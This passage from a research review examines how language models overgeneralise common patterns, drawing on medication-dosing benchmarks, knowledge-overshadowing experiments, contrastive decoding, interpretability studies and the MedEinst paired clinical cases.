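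The checklist lowered wrong approvals in every model, which suggests that the models often had the information they needed to refuse but did not use it. Some of the improvement came from general caution. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, which is worse than answering "yes" to everything.

Many questions left out a fact needed to answer them. One user asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked, without saying when they had taken it. The right answer is "ambiguous", as it would be for a question about methotrexate that doesn't name the disease. A model that says "yes" has assumed the usual circumstances. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 9.5% of the ambiguous cases, while GPT-5.6-terra recognised 78.6%. When the prompt included the dosing rules, six of the eight models got worse at recognising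 these cases, perhaps because models given a rule tend to apply it even when the facts it needs are missing.

GPT-5.6-terra mostly erred by hesitating too much rather than by overgeneralising. It correctly rejected 48.2% of the prohibited doses and approved 14.9%, so it must have answered "ambiguous" for nearly all of the remaining 37%, even though the label gave a clear "no".

DoseBench can't show how many of the wrong approvals came from overgeneralisation. A model that approves a seventh caplet may have applied the 4,000 mg limit, or it may have lost count of the caplets. Mistakes in adding up doses were probably more common because the investigators asked for explanations of only one or two sentences and switched off extended reasoning in the two newest models. A paired version of each question that gave the dose history as a running total would remove most of the arithmetic, while still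 requiring the model to choose which rule to apply.

### Prescriptions for hospital patients

Models look much stronger in written exams on prescribing errors. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a test called RxBench from textbooks for clinical pharmacists. It covers 14 kinds of error, including wrong dosing schedules, drugs unsuitable for the patient's age or pregnancy, and drugs the patient is allergic to. The researchers gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists at three Chinese hospitals and compared their answers with those of 18 models.

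On the 51 questions with a single right option, Grok-4 scored 94.1% and the most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2%, a difference of two questions. Less senior pharmacists averaged as low as 83.3%. The gap was much larger on questions with several right options, but there were only ten of these. Qwen3-235B chose exactly the right set on eight of them (80%), while no group of pharmacists did better than about 23%.

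The remaining 39 questions asked for a written review of a prescription. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best mean score, 0.431 out of 1, compared with 0.322 for the most senior pharmacists. Both scores are low, partly because an answer that named the wrong kind of error scored zero. Several models did worse than the pharmacists, including GPT-4o at 0.230. The pharmacists took the exam without the reference books they would normally have at work.

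These results are good evidence that leading models have learned many of the exceptions in pharmacy textbooks, but weaker evidence that a model will raise an exception unprompted. For the written reviews, every prompt told the model to look for problems and defined all 14 types, so it worked much like the DoseBench checklist. Textbook cases also tend to include few facts beyond the relevant ones. Yang and colleagues warn that such cases may miss the variety of real practice.

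Real hospital records are longer and messier. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions based on the records of 584 patients at an American hospital. Each question gives the patient's history and everything that has happened since admission, such as test results, scans and earlier drugs. The model must choose the right prescriptions from a list in which each option specifies a drug, a dose and a route, such as by mouth or by injection.

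This test is unusually relevant to overgeneralisation because of how its wrong options were made. For each real prescription, a language model wrote out a chain of reasons. For example, a scan shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic, but the patient is allergic to penicillin, which rules out a large family of antibiotics and leaves levofloxacin. To create a wrong option, a model then ignored or changed one of those reasons and picked the drug that would follow. Without the allergy, that drug is amoxicillin-clavulanate, a standard treatment for this kind of pneumonia. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate for the patient.

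Most of these options are therefore right for some similar patient, but not always for the common case. A question writer who ignores an allergy ends up with the usual drug, while one who changes a condition may end up with the right drug for a rarer patient. Chen and colleagues do not score these two kinds of wrong option separately, so their totals can't serve as a rate of overgeneralisation.

GPT-5 chose exactly the right prescriptions in 48.7% of the questions, the most of the 16 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 46.1%, but it did best on a score that gives credit for partly correct sets. Much of the difficulty came from the number of right options. GPT-5 answered 69.2% of questions correctly when there was one right option, but only 6% when there were seven or more. The answer key is also based on what the hospital's doctors prescribed, so it may include their mistakes.

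Chen and colleagues describe four mistakes by leading models in detail. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a blood thinner closely related to heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. It also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys remove from the body, for a patient whose blood tests showed poor kidney function. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a blood pressure drug for a patient whose high blood pressure was caused by alcohol withdrawal. Each of these three choices would be reasonable if one fact about the patient were different, so they fit overgeneralisation well. The fourth mistake fits less well, because Gemini chose a concentrated sugar solution for someone whose blood sugar was already high, and it is hard to name a common rule that would lead to that choice.

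In 137 answers, two smaller Gemini models chose a drug the patient was allergic to. The investigators asked those questions again with the allergy list repeated at the end, just before the answer. In 117 cases (85%), the model no longer chose any such drug. In those cases, the model must already have been able to connect the allergy with the drug, so missing knowledge can explain at most a small part of the 137 errors.

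This differs from the toy mixture for methotrexate, in which the model's own knowledge of the drug carried too little weight. Here the condition that should have decided the answer was in the prompt, often thousands of words before the end, but had too little influence. Repeating it may have helped by moving it closer to the answer or by signalling that it mattered. A second run that repeated an irrelevant part of the record would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

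Other results also suggest that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. On a 100-point scale, three models with extra medical training scored at most 2.2 points higher than the general models they came from. Most models did worst on questions from late in a hospital stay, when the record is longest, though GPT-5 hardly changed. GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 71.3 to 62.9 when the investigators removed the patient's history, including allergies, chronic illnesses and medicines taken at home. Removing that history would have had little effect on a model that always applied the common rule, so GPT-5-Mini does adjust to the individual patient, but not reliably enough.

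### Food and antacids with HIV medicines

Some rules are so obscure that a model may never have learned them. In March 2026, Huang, Sun and colleagues (*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, 2026) asked the free versions of five chatbots 55 questions from a Beijing hospital about HIV medicines. Two pharmacists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. ChatGPT-5.2 averaged 2.78 out of 5 for accuracy, while the four Chinese systems, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, averaged between 3.93 and 4.44.

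One question concerned ainovirine, an HIV drug on the Chinese market. Patients should take it on an empty stomach, because food raises its concentration in the blood, which increases the risk of side effects. ChatGPT answered that patients could take it with or without food. The other four chatbots gave the correct advice.

The wrong answer for ainovirine, "with or without food", matches a common pattern because it is correct for many other medicines. Huang and colleagues instead blame a lack of training data on drugs sold in China, and the success of the Chinese systems supports them. The two explanations could both be true, since a model without information about ainovirine has little to use except what is usual for other tablets. The remedy is to supply the rule if it was missing from the training data, or to make the model give it more weight if it was already there.

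A few more questions would have narrowed down the cause of the error. The investigators could have asked ChatGPT what ainovirine is, or repeated the food question with the package leaflet in the prompt. They could also have asked about rilpivirine, a related HIV drug that patients should take with a meal. The answer "with or without food" for both drugs would suggest a fixed default. If ChatGPT answered correctly for rilpivirine, that would suggest a gap in its knowledge about ainovirine. The investigators put each question to each chatbot only once. All the chatbots had internet access, so a failed search may also have contributed.

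Another question was about taking rilpivirine with antacids, which reduce how much of the drug the body absorbs. In the reference answer, the two must be taken four hours apart. In the table of example answers, ChatGPT recommended two hours and Doubao more than two, although the discussion attributes the two-hour answer to Doubao alone.

The rule is more complicated than the reference answer. Patient information from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, warns against taking antacids within two hours before rilpivirine or four hours after it. Lima Memorial's *Rilpivirine (By mouth)* gives the same intervals. The required gap therefore depends on which medicine the patient takes first. Someone who takes an antacid at noon can take rilpivirine at 2 pm, but someone who takes rilpivirine at noon should wait until 4 pm to take an antacid.

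A flat "two hours" is therefore right for one order and too short for the other. Saying "four hours" regardless of order is safe, but some patients would wait longer than necessary. The pharmacists who wrote the reference answer also left out the condition, but they erred on the side of safety.

The two-hour answer has at least two plausible explanations. A chatbot may have learned the rilpivirine rule but kept only the first half of it, or it may have repeated the general advice to keep antacids about two hours away from other medicines, which would be a clearer case of overgeneralisation. Both would produce the same wrong answer. Asking two questions that differ only in the order of the two medicines would show whether a chatbot had learned that the order matters. A third question, about a drug with a different interval, would help to show whether it was repeating the general advice.

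ChatGPT made a third kind of mistake, an omission, with Biktarvy, a combination tablet for HIV. According to the reference answer, a patient who forgets a dose should take it if no more than 18 hours have passed, and otherwise skip it. ChatGPT advised taking the missed dose as soon as possible and gave no time limit, so a patient who remembered after 20 hours and followed this advice would take a dose they should skip. ChatGPT gave the advice that many medicines share but left out the time limit, which varies between drugs. For rilpivirine, the limit is 12 hours, according to product information published by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator.

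Across all five chatbots, ratings were lowest for questions about special groups of patients, such as children, whose needs often differ from the usual ones. Like the lower scores for patients with poor kidney function, these ratings could reflect either overgeneralisation or a shortage of training text. The category had only five questions, and the ratings also covered clarity and completeness. Outsiders also cannot check how often the rules for ainovirine appeared in ChatGPT's training data, because OpenAI does not publish it.

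## Rare facts displaced by common ones in controlled training

Researchers who write the training text themselves can decide how often each fact appears in it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their training text contained only true statements, but the models still produced false ones by combining the wording of a rare fact with the answer from a common one. The researchers called this *overshadowing*. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for how often it happens and a method for reducing it.

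### From true statements to false answers

The 2024 study began with Olmo-7B, a model whose training text is public. When the researchers asked it for outstanding male nurses, its list included a woman and a man from the world of soccer. They counted 112,177 mentions of the dominant combination in the training text and 5,124 of the overshadowed one, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

Examples like this are only suggestive. The model also named men when the researchers asked for female AI scientists, but the count there was 431 to 0, so the training text may have contained nothing to overshadow. It named Einstein when they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, but the ratio was only 1.6 to 1, so frequency was probably not the main cause.

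To test this more cleanly, the researchers needed pairs of facts that share most of their wording. The 2025 paper illustrates the design with two greetings, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The *shared wording* is "Happy", and the *distinguishing words* are "New" and "Groundhog". If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common greeting has overshadowed the rare one, even though the training data contained no false greetings.

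Most of the actual training statements were less natural. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers picked every token at random from a model's vocabulary, so the statements had no meaning. In other experiments, they fine-tuned existing models, continuing their training on a small set of new texts. One set placed five invented events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. "True" here means only that an answer agrees with the training text.

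The common answer in these sets is common because many different cases share it, not because one sentence is repeated. The design is therefore a good stand-in for the methotrexate example, in which many different tablets share the answer "daily".

### Popularity, length and the rate of overshadowing

*Relative popularity*, P, is the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare answer. Five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul give P = 5.

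*Relative length*, L, compares the length of the whole question with the length of its distinguishing words, in tokens:

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens

In the paper's example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with the name of the politician Kim Jong Un. This prompt shares six words with one about a famous politician and differs only in "singer", so L is (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. *Model size*, S, is the number of parameters.

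To measure overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues used two rates. The recall rate, RR, is the share of common questions for which the model gives the common answer, which is correct there. The hallucination rate, HR, is the share of rare questions for which it gives that same answer, which is now wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR ÷ RR

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common questions (RR) and 45% of the rare ones, R is 45/90, or 50%. Dividing by RR keeps a poorly trained model from looking good just because it hasn't learned the common answer.

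This measure comes close to the three-part test for overgeneralisation. RR measures whether the model gets the common case right, and HR counts only errors that match the common answer. In the synthetic experiments, the questions in each pair also differ only in their distinguishing words. The sets about invented events are less strict because the entire description of the event changes.

### The log-linear law

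According to Zhang and colleagues, the rate of overshadowing rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor:

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

R(L) = β log(L/Lc)

R(S) = γ log(S/Sc)

The constants α, β and γ determine how steeply each line rises, and Pc, Lc and Sc are the values at which the lines would reach zero. The researchers estimated all six from their results. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying P by ten adds the same amount to R whether P rises from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100.

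In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the dates of invented events. The hallucination rate was 45.7% with ten common statements for each rare one, and 70.5% with a hundred. This tenfold rise in P added 24.8 percentage points, which is α if the logarithm has base 10.

A straight line through these two results would give

45.7 + 24.8 × log(25/10) ≈ 55.6%

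at P = 25, and 63.0% at P = 50. The measured rates were 50.4% and 58.8%, so the line is a fair approximation but runs four to five points too high in the middle. It also has to stop somewhere, because it would reach 100% at a P of about 1,500.

The table gives the hallucination rates at P = 10 and P = 100 for each model and task. The tasks were to give the date or location of an event, identify a person's gender, or answer a question containing "not".

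| Model | Date | Location | Gender | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% → 70.5% | 51.2% → 74.4% | 57.8% → 68.2% | 72.7% → 83.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% → 59.4% | 49.8% → 70.5% | 50.6% → 75.3% | 73.6% → 88.3% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% → 45.9% | 28.8% → 76.0% | 46.2% → 53.1% | 67.8% → 85.6% |
| Phi-2-2.8B | 23.1% → 50.1% | 32.6% → 67.9% | 44.0% → 53.2% | 63.1% → 69.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% → 26.3% | 30.4% → 60.0% | 42.4% → 48.2% | 33.3% → 41.7% |

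The rate rose in all 20 combinations, by between 5.8 and 47.2 points. It did not rise at every intermediate step, as Pythia-410M's rate on negation fell from 44.4% at P = 25 to 36.1% at P = 50. There is good evidence that the rate rises overall, but the size of the rise over a tenfold step varies greatly between tasks and models.

The 2025 paper covers values of P from 2 to 100, values of L from 1 to 100, and models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers varied one factor at a time, holding P and L at 5 otherwise. They then used the lines they had fitted to random strings to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The average relative error was 8.0%, which is four percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

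Such accuracy is surprising given the 2024 figures. In those experiments, Llama-2-7B's rate at P = 10 was 45.7% for dates but 78.5% for random strings, and no single line can predict both to within 8%. Either the newer experiments gave more uniform results or the constants had to change with the task. If the constants change, a developer would need some measurements from a new task before using the law to make predictions about it.

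The experiments also did not vary the number of rare statements. Each sample set in the 2025 paper contains only one, so a higher P always meant more common statements. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a fairly frequent fact can lose out to a much more frequent one. To test this, they would have to compare, say, a set of 100 common statements and one rare statement with a set of 10,000 common statements and 100 rare ones. The ratio is the same, but a model might well learn a fact that it sees in 100 different statements.

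### A dead cat in Schrödinger's box

Outsiders cannot change P or S for a commercial model, so Zhang and colleagues changed L by adding words to a question. They used Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment in which someone seals a live cat in a box with a radioactive atom that may trigger a poison. In the usual version, the cat has a 50% chance of being alive when the box is opened.

The researchers asked GPT-4o for the chance of finding a cat alive when it had been dead from the start. When the question was one short sentence, the model correctly answered 0%. They then described a sealed box with a list of contents, beginning with "A dead cat" and continuing with radioactive material. This time the model wrongly answered 50%, the standard answer for Schrödinger's cat, which starts out alive.

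The change fits the law, because "dead" is a smaller part of the longer question. But the longer question also resembles the textbook version more closely, and that may matter more than the number of words. Padding the short question with irrelevant text to match the longer one's length could have separated the two effects. This single pair of questions is a good illustration, but it does not measure how often GPT-4o makes this mistake.

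The paper's other examples vary just as loosely. DeepSeek-V3 listed Kaplan, who wrote a famous paper on scaling laws, as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title. A Qwen model identified Yoshua Bengio, a well-known Canadian computer scientist, as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

### Is overshadowing really overgeneralisation?

In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similarly different training examples would adjust a model's parameters. High similarity suggests that the model is learning something the examples share. Overshadowing rose with this similarity, and also when the researchers increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and usually helps a model to generalise. The weight decay result is fairly direct evidence, because the researchers changed the setting instead of only observing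 a correlation.

Both papers add a mathematical argument. In simplified form, it puts an upper limit on a model's error for new examples of the common kind:

error ≤ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

m is the number of common statements, C measures how flexible the model is, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. The factor μ gets smaller as the shared wording gets longer. The limit therefore falls when there are more of the common statements or when their shared wording is longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model generalises the common pattern better under the same conditions that make the pattern overshadow rare facts more.

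The argument is weaker than the experiments. The formula gives an upper limit on the error for common statements but does not cover rare ones, so the link to overshadowing rests on the similarity of two trends. Lowering that limit does not guarantee a lower error either. The formula's last term shrinks with the square root of m, which does not by itself imply a logarithmic law.

### Contrastive decoding

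If the general pattern drowns out a specific word, a program might estimate the general pattern's contribution and remove it. This is the idea behind CoDA, short for "Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge", which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It needs no further training and works while the model is producing an answer:

1. The program masks one word of the question and runs the model on both versions.
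2. It compares the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If masking a word hardly changes them, the model was making little use of that word.
3. It repeats this for the other words and calculates a score to find the one that is overshadowed.
4. For each plausible answer, it subtracts the log-probability without that word from the log-probability with it, and picks the answer with the highest result.

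The toy mixture for methotrexate shows what the subtraction does. With the full question, "daily" had a probability of about 61% and "weekly" 39%. Suppose that the program has picked out "methotrexate" as the overshadowed word. Without it, only the general pattern remains, with 98% for "daily" and 2% for "weekly". Using natural logarithms, the results are

daily: log(0.61) − log(0.98) ≈ −0.5

weekly: log(0.39) − log(0.02) ≈ 3.0

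"Weekly" now wins easily, because the name of the drug made it about twenty times more probable.

The same subtraction can also produce a wrong answer. For an ordinary once-daily tablet, the model might give "daily" 97% when the question names the drug and 98% when it does not. Naming the drug raises "weekly" from 2% to 3%, so subtraction again selects "weekly", which is wrong here. CoDA therefore depends on step 3, which decides whether to subtract. Zhang and colleagues report that their detector predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18% to 53%, depending on the task. This is much better than asking the model beforehand whether it was confident, which reached at most 5.3%, but the detector is still often wrong.

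On questions with no special trap, CoDA did little damage. Llama-2-7B's scores on five general tests moved by between −1.8 and +2.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried CoDA on three sets of questions that do contain a trap. MemoTrap includes requests such as completing "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" instead of "words". NQ-Swap changes a name in a source passage and checks whether the model's answer follows the changed passage. The third set comes from their own overshadowing experiments. In the table, "ordinary" is the percentage of correct answers when the model always takes the most probable token, and the other columns give the change from that figure in percentage points. For "consistent sample", the model generated several answers and selected the one that agreed best with the others, a loose form of majority voting.

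| Task | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | CoDA | Consistent sample | Mistral-7B, ordinary | CoDA | Consistent sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap: proverb endings | 28.8% | +13.1 | −1.2 | 31.3% | +11.2 | +1.3 |
| MemoTrap: proverb translation | 47.5% | +8.7 | +4.9 | 49.4% | +9.2 | +2.1 |
| MemoTrap: hate speech | 9.0% | +7.0 | −1.0 | 14.0% | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| MemoTrap: history of science | 33.4% | +5.5 | −0.5 | 36.7% | +7.0 | −0.8 |
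| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | +18.3 | +0.9 | 12.6% | +15.1 | −1.2 |
| Overshadowing: dates | 41.4% | +23.6 | −1.2 | 39.5% | +21.7 | −1.6 |
| Overshadowing: random strings | 20.8% | +26.0 | −4.4 | 21.6% | +27.9 | −0.8 |

CoDA helped on every task, but with it Llama-2-7B still got only 26.8% correct on NQ-Swap, and the method worked less well as P and L grew. It also requires access to the model's probabilities and many extra runs, because it masks words one by one.

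Choosing the most consistent sample made the results worse in nine of the 14 cases. If the model is more likely to give the common answer, most samples will contain it, so a vote tends to select the wrong answer. Using repeated sampling to detect errors has the same weakness.

Repeating the neglected condition did not help much either. In the 2024 experiments, it lowered Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate on dates from 45.7% to 43.8% at P = 10, but the rate on random strings rose from 56.3% to 60.4%. In RxEval's hospital questions, by contrast, repeating the allergy list corrected most of the allergy errors. The questions about invented events were short, so repeating the condition brought it little closer to the answer, and the link between the condition and the answer was itself weak.

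### Overshadowing during training

The law describes models at the end of their training. To see what happens during training, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed PhantomCircuit, a method described in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They trained four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random strings. Each question had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. After every pass through the data, they tested the models on 500 common and 500 rare questions.

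The rate of overshadowing often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. The performance of Sabatelli's small networks similarly dipped and then recovered on the shifted stretch of a curve.

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the training algorithm, which reduces the model's total error over all statements. Most of this error comes from the common statements at first, because there are so many of them, so the algorithm mainly corrects those. Once the model predicts them well, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining error, and the algorithm starts correcting them too. The measured shares of the error fit this explanation in all the model sizes they plotted.

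This result limits how we can interpret the log-linear law. Zhang and colleagues found high rates of overshadowing after 40 passes through the training data. Both groups used the same learning rate, and the same batch size for their Pythia models, so the amount of training relative to the data is a likely reason for the difference. Stopping training earlier or later could make the difference between severe overshadowing and none.

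Huang and colleagues found that a higher popularity (P) made overshadowing both start and end sooner, a less simple effect than the law suggests. It ended sooner because they kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher P left fewer rare statements for the model to learn. Larger datasets contained more rare statements, so recovery took longer.

A commercial model is trained on far more text, usually with only one or a few passes over most of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that training ends before the model has fully learned many rare facts, which would explain why overshadowing persists in finished models. They did not test this on such a model, but it would fit the good results on methotrexate, a well-documented exception.

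### Attention to the deciding word

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the networks, focusing on *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The distinguishing word was one token in five, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give it 20%. Heads that gave it more than 20% appeared among the parts that mattered for the answer as overshadowing faded, and some of these heads dropped out of that group when overshadowing grew.

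In one network, an attention head in layer 5 passed information about the distinguishing word to the next component, and at that layer the rare answer overtook the common one. This is consistent with the error coming from neglect of the condition, but the correlation does not show which came first.

An intervention provides somewhat stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter model that answered a rare question with the answer to a more common one, and removed connections that contributed little to telling the two questions apart. The reduced network then answered correctly, so the information had been present but other parts of the network had outweighed it. The paper gives no success rate over many questions, and the method requires a separate search for each question.

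Chughtai and colleagues had already identified some of the components that respond to the general form of a question and could outweigh a rare fact. They traced each attention head's contribution to particular words in the prompt. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", *relation heads* responded to "plays the sport of" and raised the scores of many sports without favouring basketball. *Mixed heads* drew on both the name and the relation. Other layers also raised the scores of many answers of the requested type.

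Relation heads help to explain why a wrong attribute is so often of the right kind. A question about a dosing interval, for example, would presumably lead them to raise the scores of many intervals. For prompts asking for a country's capital, these heads raised some cities' scores more than others, in nearly the same order whatever the country. If the heads that respond to the name contribute too little, this ordering could determine the answer. This is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues studied only successful recall.

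### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

A model that lacks a specific fact could decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic investigated the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that the model declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Recognising a name is enough to inhibit it.

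IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer, but it began to hallucinate when the researchers artificially activated its signal for a familiar name. Because they intervened on the network itself, the result is good evidence that the familiarity signal can cause a false answer.

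A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested detail. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes similar signals in a small model from Google. In Arabic, that model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet the researchers could still manipulate its recognition of the name in the usual way.

These findings suggest how a model might get a drug dose wrong. Asked about a common antibiotic during continuous dialysis, it may recognise the drug's name and so not answer "I don't know", even if it has learned little about dosing during that treatment. The general form of the question may then lead it to give the dose that is usual for other patients. For an obscure drug, the model might still answer "I don't know", which would make a well-known drug with a little-known exception more dangerous. This is conjecture, because none of these studies traced a dosing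 question.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues found that common facts displace rare ones more often in larger models. In 2025 they attributed this to compression, arguing that a larger model captures patterns more efficiently and so merges rare facts into common ones. If this held for current systems, the most capable models would be especially prone to such errors.

Their own figures only modestly support this. In the 2024 experiments with random strings, Zhang and colleagues compared five models of the Pythia family, which share a design. The average hallucination rate was 77.3% for the smallest, with 160 million parameters, and 78.4% for one nearly nine times as large. Only the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, had a clearly higher rate, at 82.1%. At P = 100, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%.

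The trend looks much stronger across model families, but those models differ in more than size. The 2025 paper also leaves unclear how much their earlier training contributed. It states that all models in the synthetic experiments started from scratch, yet its appendix gives the computing time needed to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the same data. The dataset was tiny, at 19.6 million tokens according to the text or 1.96 million according to a table.

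In experiments by Huang and colleagues, overshadowing started earlier in larger models but also disappeared faster. A larger model could therefore look better or worse than a smaller one, depending on when the researchers measure it.

Larger models mostly do better in studies of ordinary factual questions. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves with model size and with the frequency of the topic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size within one model family. A model that answers 90% of rare questions correctly can give the common answer to at most 10% of them, so overshadowing on any given set of facts must eventually fall as accuracy rises.

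*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that improvements tend to concentrate on frequent facts, while models retain rare ones less reliably. But frequency does not fully determine which individual facts a model learns or retains. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through training and found that they forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

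A larger model may still do worse when the deciding fact is in the prompt and contradicts what it learned in training. *When Less is More* (2026) describes cases where greater size is a disadvantage in models that compress a text for later use. In its example of one failure, "knowledge overwriting", the source text states that Einstein was born in France. The compressed version changes this to Germany, his real birthplace, and so misreports the text.

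The overshadowing experiments tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, without search or the extended reasoning of newer systems. They show that imbalanced training text can cause a model to overgeneralise, but their rates are not reliable estimates for a current chatbot. It is even less certain that larger models make this error more often. But capable systems do still miss deciding facts. In the paired medication questions, the best of 28 models got both versions right less than half the time.

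## Clinical cases and riddles with one decisive detail changed

Paired cases are the most direct test of overgeneralisation. If a model answers the ordinary version correctly and repeats that answer for the altered one, that single pair meets all three criteria for overgeneralisation.

Results are harder to interpret when a model gets the ordinary version right but gives an answer to the altered one that is wrong for both. The model may have reacted to the change without understanding it, or its answers may just vary from run to run. It therefore matters how a study of pairs counts these cases.

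### The Einstellung effect

Psychologists studied a similar failure in people long before language models. In the *Einstellung effect*, a familiar solution comes to mind so readily that it blocks a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about water jars. In one of them, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar and pour off the first jar once and the smallest twice:

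127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

After solving several problems this way, many people also used the method for jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. It works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. A problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25 is the closest to overgeneralisation, because the method gives 42 when the right answer is 28 − 3.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models may be prone to the same effect because they learn by predicting common patterns of text. The comparison describes behaviour and does not imply that the cause is the same in people and in models.

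### How MedEinst alters a patient's case

The largest test of this kind in medicine comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. They started from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients with 49 diseases, and made 5,383 pairs in four steps:

1. They selected patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor had almost the same probability in the dataset, with a gap of less than 0.5%.
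2. A language model rewrote each patient's data as a first-person account.
3. A language model picked out the finding that best distinguished the correct disease from its competitor. It replaced this with a finding typical of the competitor and left the rest of the account alone.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the altered case. The pair stayed in the test if at least two of them agreed that the case now pointed to the competitor.

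In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. Both versions mention a family history of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the original version, he once had a spontaneous pneumothorax himself, and the correct diagnosis is that he has another. In the altered version, he once had a deep vein thrombosis instead, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. The model diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

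The altered finding makes an embolism more likely but does not rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would want a scan before deciding. The wrong answer here is more defensible than one that gives a daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis.

Four experienced physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cases were plausible and the edit was minimal. They approved 96.1%. That figure doesn't quite fit the paper's other results, because a pair had to pass all seven questions and one question had a pass rate of only 94.3%. The quality looks high either way. The physicians only reviewed the pairs, so the study did not test how often doctors would make the same mistakes.

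### What the trap rate counts

Chen and colleagues' main measure is the *bias trap rate*, the share of pairs in which a model repeated its diagnosis of the original case for the altered case, counting only pairs where the original diagnosis was correct.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the original cases correctly, and its trap rate was 51.87%. It therefore fell into the trap in

0.5430 × 0.5187 ≈ 0.28

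or about 28% of all pairs, roughly 1,500 of the 5,383. It got both cases right in 15.78%. In another 10% or so, it got the original right but gave some third answer to the altered case. It got the original wrong in the rest.

The first three columns of figures in the table come from Chen and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those figures and cover only the pairs in which the model answered the original correctly.

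| Model | Original right | Both right | Trap rate | Altered case right | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30% | 15.78% | 51.87% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58% | 10.97% | 60.90% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09% | 12.36% | 42.98% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.12% | 11.28% | 54.19% | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25% | 11.86% | 43.46% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
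| Qwen3-235B | 40.51% | 11.40% | 43.32% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.93% | 3.20% | 36.74% | 21.4% | 41.8% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.68% | 6.17% | 54.20% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| ECR-Agent with Qwen3-32B | 69.49% | 24.21% | 33.75% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

A program that guessed at random between the two diseases would also have a trap rate of about 50%, because it would repeat the old diagnosis in half of the cases it had first got right. But on the altered cases it would give the new diagnosis as often as the old one. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as it gave the new one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times as often. This imbalance is better evidence than the trap rate that the changed finding had too little influence.

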